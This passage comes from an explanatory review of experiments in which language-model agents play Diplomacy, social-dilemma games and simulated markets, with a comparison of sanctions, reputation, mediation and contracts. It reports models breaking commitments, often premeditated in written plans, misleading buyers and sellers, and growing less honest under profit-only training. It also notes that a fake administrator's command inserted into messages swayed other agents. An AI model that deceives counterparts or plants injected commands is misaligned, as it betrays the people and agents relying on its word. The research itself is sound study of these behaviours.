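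The researchers did not compare results after kept and broken promises, so these games do not show whether breaking promises helped a player. Staying friendly may have done some harm. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even when it had a large army, and the researchers suspected that this made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. They had o3 and Kimi-K2 play again without negotiation, using a score that adds up years survived and centres held, with a bonus for an early win. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in these games, compared with 0.65 when they could negotiate. But the gap may have been smaller with negotiation because Kimi-K2 gains more from talking than o3 does.

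Language models also seem easier to win back than DeepMind's defensive agents, which never forgive. In a separate experiment, all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one negotiation phase to improve its standing. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, although lies succeeded only 11% of the time. Inserting a fake administrator's command into the messages succeeded 31% of the time. Mistral-Small played all the targets, and an attempt counted as a success if the target stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, even though it might still have attacked.

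### Plans, announcements and actions

Free conversation makes it hard to tell what an agent has promised, let alone what it intended. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, avoided this problem by using simpler games with a fixed procedure. Five agents play together, and each round has three stages:

1. Each agent privately writes down the action it plans to take and what it will announce.
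2. The agents publicly announce their actions one after another, each seeing the earlier announcements.
3. Having seen all the announcements, each agent privately chooses its actual action.

The announcements bind nobody. After each round, the agents see what everyone did and give each other trust scores from 1 to 5, which the program includes in their instructions for the next round. They played six games:

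- **Diner's Dilemma:** diners who will split the bill equally each order a cheap or an expensive meal.
- **El Farol Bar:** each agent decides whether to go to a bar that is fun only if fewer than half of them go.
- **Volunteer's Dilemma:** at least one agent must pay a cost, or all of them lose.
- **Tragedy of the Commons:** each agent catches up to five fish from a lake that collapses if they take too many.
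- **Public Goods:** each agent puts up to five tokens into a shared pool that also benefits those who contribute nothing.
- **Weakest Link:** each agent chooses how much costly effort to make, and the lowest effort determines everyone's reward.

The researchers first tested groups of five copies of the same model. Each group played ten rounds of a game, and the researchers repeated this 20 times, giving 1,000 decisions per model per game. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its commitments in the Diner's Dilemma but only 15.3% in Weakest Link. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none in Weakest Link and 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama 4 Maverick ranged from 10.2% in the Tragedy of the Commons to 98.6% in El Farol. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

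The incentives explain part of this variation. In Weakest Link, an agent that promises a large effort and makes a small one lowers its own reward along with everyone else's, so it has little reason to mislead. Agents have more reason to mislead in the Diner's Dilemma. If all five order cheap meals, each gets 3 points, and if all order expensive ones, each gets 2. A lone diner who orders an expensive meal gets 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8. Each agent therefore wants the others to order cheaply and has a reason to promise to do the same.

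### How the researchers measured premeditation

A broken commitment counts as premeditated if the agent's announcement already differed from its private plan:

premeditation rate = broken commitments where the announcement differed from the plan / all broken commitments.

An agent that plans an expensive meal, announces a cheap one and then orders the expensive one has premeditated its breach. If it plans and announces a cheap meal but then changes its mind and orders the expensive one, the breach is impulsive. In games with six possible actions, an agent might plan 5, announce 3 and play 0. The paper's text excludes such cases from premeditated breaches, but its formula includes them.

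In the conditions with the most broken commitments, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated. The main exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where only 4.5% were. It usually planned and announced the same action, then did something else after seeing the others' announcements.

On Marsili's definition, the language models look more like liars than DeepMind's deviators, because they often wrote down a plan to break a promise before making it. But Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the model's choice. They may also have encouraged premeditation through their instructions. They told each agent to maximise its outcome, asked separately what it would do and what it would say, and showed it its plan again before the final choice.

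Breaking a commitment did not always hurt anyone. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its commitments by announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones. Its groups averaged 2.99 points per agent, almost the best they could jointly achieve. GPT-5.2 broke nearly as many by announcing cheap meals and then ordering expensive ones, and the agents in its groups got 2 points each.

### Changes over ten rounds

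The table shows how the percentage of broken commitments changed in groups of identical models.

| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Diner's Dilemma | 100% | 6% in the second round, then 12% to 28% |
| GPT-5.2, Public Goods | 97% to 100% | 1% in the ninth round |
| Claude, Public Goods | 97% to 100% | 8% in the tenth round |
| Claude, Tragedy of the Commons | 95% | 41% in the tenth round |
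| Llama, Weakest Link | 72% | 10% in the tenth round |
| GPT-5.2, Weakest Link | 57% | 11% in the tenth round |
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 90% to 100% | 90% to 100% |
| Llama, El Farol | 95% to 100% | 95% to 100% |
| Llama, Public Goods | 83% to 91% | 83% to 91% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 10% | 33% to 38% by the fifth round |

In six of these ten cases, agents broke their word at the start and became more honest later, the opposite of the Learned Deviator's timing. One reason for the difference is that in the games Shi and colleagues used, nobody can refuse to play with a liar, and the last round offers no special prize.

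Agents could become more honest without cooperating more. When the researchers grouped one Claude agent with four GPT-5.2 agents, all five ordered expensive meals in every round of the Diner's Dilemma. In the first round, about 90% of them falsely announced cheap meals. By the fourth, they all announced expensive meals truthfully, and their trust in each other had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0, but they still earned 2 points each. The agents probably stopped lying because nobody believed them any longer, so lying gained them nothing.

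### Models that believe what others announce

In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent scored lower than the four agents of another model in its group. It averaged 0.82 points against 2.37 for each of four GPT-5.2 agents. In a group with four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 against 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap meals, while the others ordered expensive ones whatever Llama announced.

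Baseline Negotiators lost to deviators in 2022 for much the same reason. Hearing the others' promises first made things worse for Llama. When it announced last, its average fell to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Unlike a Baseline Negotiator, Llama could see who had lied in earlier rounds, but it did not learn to protect itself.

The size of the loss depends on the game. In Public Goods, the gap between the single agent and the majority was at most 0.45 points. It was smaller in Weakest Link, El Farol and the Volunteer's Dilemma, where an agent that believes a false announcement does not directly give its points to the others.

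### Training for profit alone

None of these experiments shows where the dishonesty comes from. The models learned from human writing, and then from further training that their developers designed for many purposes. The 2022 experiments also left open whether agents would become less honest if they learned only from their own payoffs.

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this directly with a buyer and a seller bargaining over groceries. Each has a private price limit. For a bag of rice, the seller might accept no less than $1 and the buyer might pay no more than $2. In each round, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Any price between the limits benefits both, and Nash's bargaining solution would be $1.50, halfway between them.

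Five models with no special training were already fairly dishonest. GPT-5.2, a judge that could see the true price limits, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness, even against the agent's own interest). When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, meaning it mostly misled without lying outright. But the deception did not get it a better price. For example, when only the seller knew both limits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the buyer still got 70% of the available gain.

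The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with two standard reinforcement learning methods. The reward was the agent's share of the gain from trade, or zero if there was no deal, and it neither favoured nor penalised honesty. A trained buyer facing an untrained seller lowered the price by about 45% of the available gain, or 45 cents in the rice example, and its honesty rating fell by 0.35. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% to 47%, and their honesty fell by up to 0.72. With one of the methods, the average price rose above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by agreeing.

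Training for profit made these agents less honest by the judge's ratings, as the 2022 results suggested it would. The untrained opponents were fixed, like Baseline Negotiators, and could not learn from being exploited. Buyers did not become more wary even when the researchers trained both sides together. When neither side knew the other's limit, sellers became less honest, by 0.24 or 0.43 points depending on the method, while buyers became slightly more trusting. The agents made fewer deals, and in some conditions their combined gain fell by up to 14% of what was available.

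The experiment measures honesty about prices, not whether agents keep agreements, because every deal takes effect automatically. It also used one small model, with its written reasoning switched off. In one example, the trained and untrained agents sent nearly the same pleasantries, and only the trained agents' prices became more extreme, so part of the fall in honesty may reflect how the judge interpreted tougher offers. The agents never met again, so they had no reason to protect a reputation. The experiment also had no equivalent of DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents, against which caution won more games.

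### Choosing and paying for sanctions

DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents punish because their program requires it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* describes an experiment in which language models could decide whether to punish. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens, joined one of two groups and chose how many tokens to put into that group's pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members.

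One of the groups allowed sanctions. Its members had another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away. The table compares some of the models with people who played a similar game in an earlier study by Gürerk and colleagues.

| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
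|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The models with the highest contributions almost always chose the group with sanctions, but then gave rewards and hardly ever punished, whereas people gave about five punishments for every three rewards. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, mostly avoided the group with sanctions, and 69% of the time it contributed a quarter of its tokens or less.

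An agent that scored outcomes as DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents do, with α = 1, would punish readily here, because it would lose one token for every three the offender lost. The models clearly did not follow such a rule, but this is weak evidence that they would refuse to punish a traitor. Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had no free riders in their groups, so they had little to punish. The agents could not communicate, so none had broken a promise, and they received new identities each round, so none could hold a grudge. The results show that these models did not need punishment to cooperate with copies of themselves, but not what they would do after a betrayal.

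### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Kramár and colleagues suggested repeated games, reputation systems and courts as ways to make honesty last. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such arrangements using six language models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. They had the models play each other in every combination and told each one to maximise its own points. The arrangements were:

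- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and can see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round and can see the new partner's recent record. A fuller version also includes the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** players can let a mediator choose for them. They know in advance what it will do.
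- **Contracts:** players can agree on payments that depend on their actions, as in the formal contracts described earlier.

For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a design and the group voted on which one to use. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player who delegates alone. A player who delegates then gets 2 points if the other also delegates, and 1 if the other defects. A player who defects without delegating gets 1 either way. Delegating is therefore at least as good as defecting, and neither player has to trust the other.

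The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0% is the payoff if all players defect and 100% is the payoff if all cooperate. The last column shows the results after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2% | 2.1% |
| Reputation, fuller record | 22.7% | not calculated |
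| Reputation, partner's record only | 32.1% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| Mediation | 69.5% | 100.0% |
| Contracts | 80.1% | 99.9% |

The result for repetition supports the suggestion that agents should meet again after a breach. Selection then raised cooperation almost to the maximum, because models that defected lost the cooperation of others and became rare. But selection chose only among six existing models, so it could not produce a strategy tuned against a cooperative population. The Learned Deviator shows that such a strategy can still gain a small advantage.

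Reputation did much worse than expected, although in theory it can support full cooperation, as the other arrangements can. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with partners who had no record. Against partners who had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. Because they were willing to punish but slow to reward good behaviour, one defection could spread through a chain of changing partners. Giving the models more information made the results worse. Letting Diplomacy agents learn about breaches they did not suffer themselves, as has been proposed, may therefore not help unless the agents can interpret those records sensibly.

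The researchers also varied the chance of another round between 70% and 90%, which hardly affected cooperation in the repeated games. This is consistent with the theory, since every value they tried was above the 50% threshold for the prisoner's dilemma.

These results show that language models can often design an effective arrangement for themselves. In the public goods game, 94% of the contracts they proposed made cooperating at least as good for each player as any other choice, whatever the others did. One good proposal was usually enough, because the other agents voted for it. The results don't directly measure whether agents keep promises, since a mediator or a contract takes effect automatically.

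### Sanctions and courts in a marketplace

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tested a wider range of arrangements in a simulated market where agents can talk freely and cheat. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produce one of three goods and lose 1 point for each unit they make. They gain 3 points for each unit they consume of the other two goods, so they have to trade. An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

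The market ran for 200 rounds. After 50 rounds, the researchers added four agents that always cheat, then four more after 100 rounds and eight more after 150. They ran the market once for each arrangement and added up the average points that the honest agents earned per round:

| Arrangement | Rounds 1 to 50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator that guarantees delivery | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut and form trading links | 339 | 1,352 |
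| Regulator that warns, fines and suspends | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints | 206 | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay for | 189 | 685 |

Each result in this table comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. The results for sanctions and courts are so far below the rest that chance is a less likely explanation.

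An agent could pay 1 point to take 3 points from any other agent, without the target learning who did it. Ng and Shen attribute the poor result to free-riding, with each agent leaving punishment to the others, but that cannot be the whole explanation. If nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as it did with communication only. Instead, honest agents earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before the permanent cheats arrived. Either agents punished each other and destroyed points by doing so, or the possibility of punishment disrupted trade in some other way. The paper's main text does not include a count of sanctions that would settle this.

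The court's result is also puzzling because a valid complaint earned the victim 2 points: the filing fee was 1 point, and the victim received 3 if the court found the other agent guilty. The guilty agent lost 5 points, and an agent that made a false complaint lost 2 on top of the fee. Ng and Shen write that the fee and the risk of a fine discouraged agents from complaining. If so, the agents were too cautious and missed points they could have won. The court that Kramár and colleagues suggested would also have little effect if victims did not use it.

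Contracts performed best in the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues but did worse than plain communication here. One reason is that agents had to propose, review and sign a separate contract for each trade. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with communication only. They also broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due, even though the penalty was 6 points, twice the value of a unit of goods. The permanent cheats may account for some of these breaches. Mediation did well in both studies. It took one step and was free, because the simulation supplied an honest mediator.

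Differences in what the two studies measured explain much of the apparent conflict between the failure of sanctions and the 2022 finding that Sanctioning Agents were a stronger defence than Binary Negotiators. DeepMind's researchers compared the two sides' win rates in a game where whatever a punisher and a traitor lose goes to the other players. In the marketplace, each sanction destroys 4 points that nobody else receives, so agents that punish could finish with more points than the cheats but fewer than if they had done nothing.

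Agents can avoid this cost by refusing to deal with cheats, and the marketplace agents could refuse under every arrangement. Each recorded its trades with every partner and could reject any offer, much as a Binary Negotiator turns down a known traitor. That may be why the market survived on communication alone, even when nearly half its members were permanent cheats. Letting agents cut links to cheats and find new partners raised honest agents' total earnings by another 12%.
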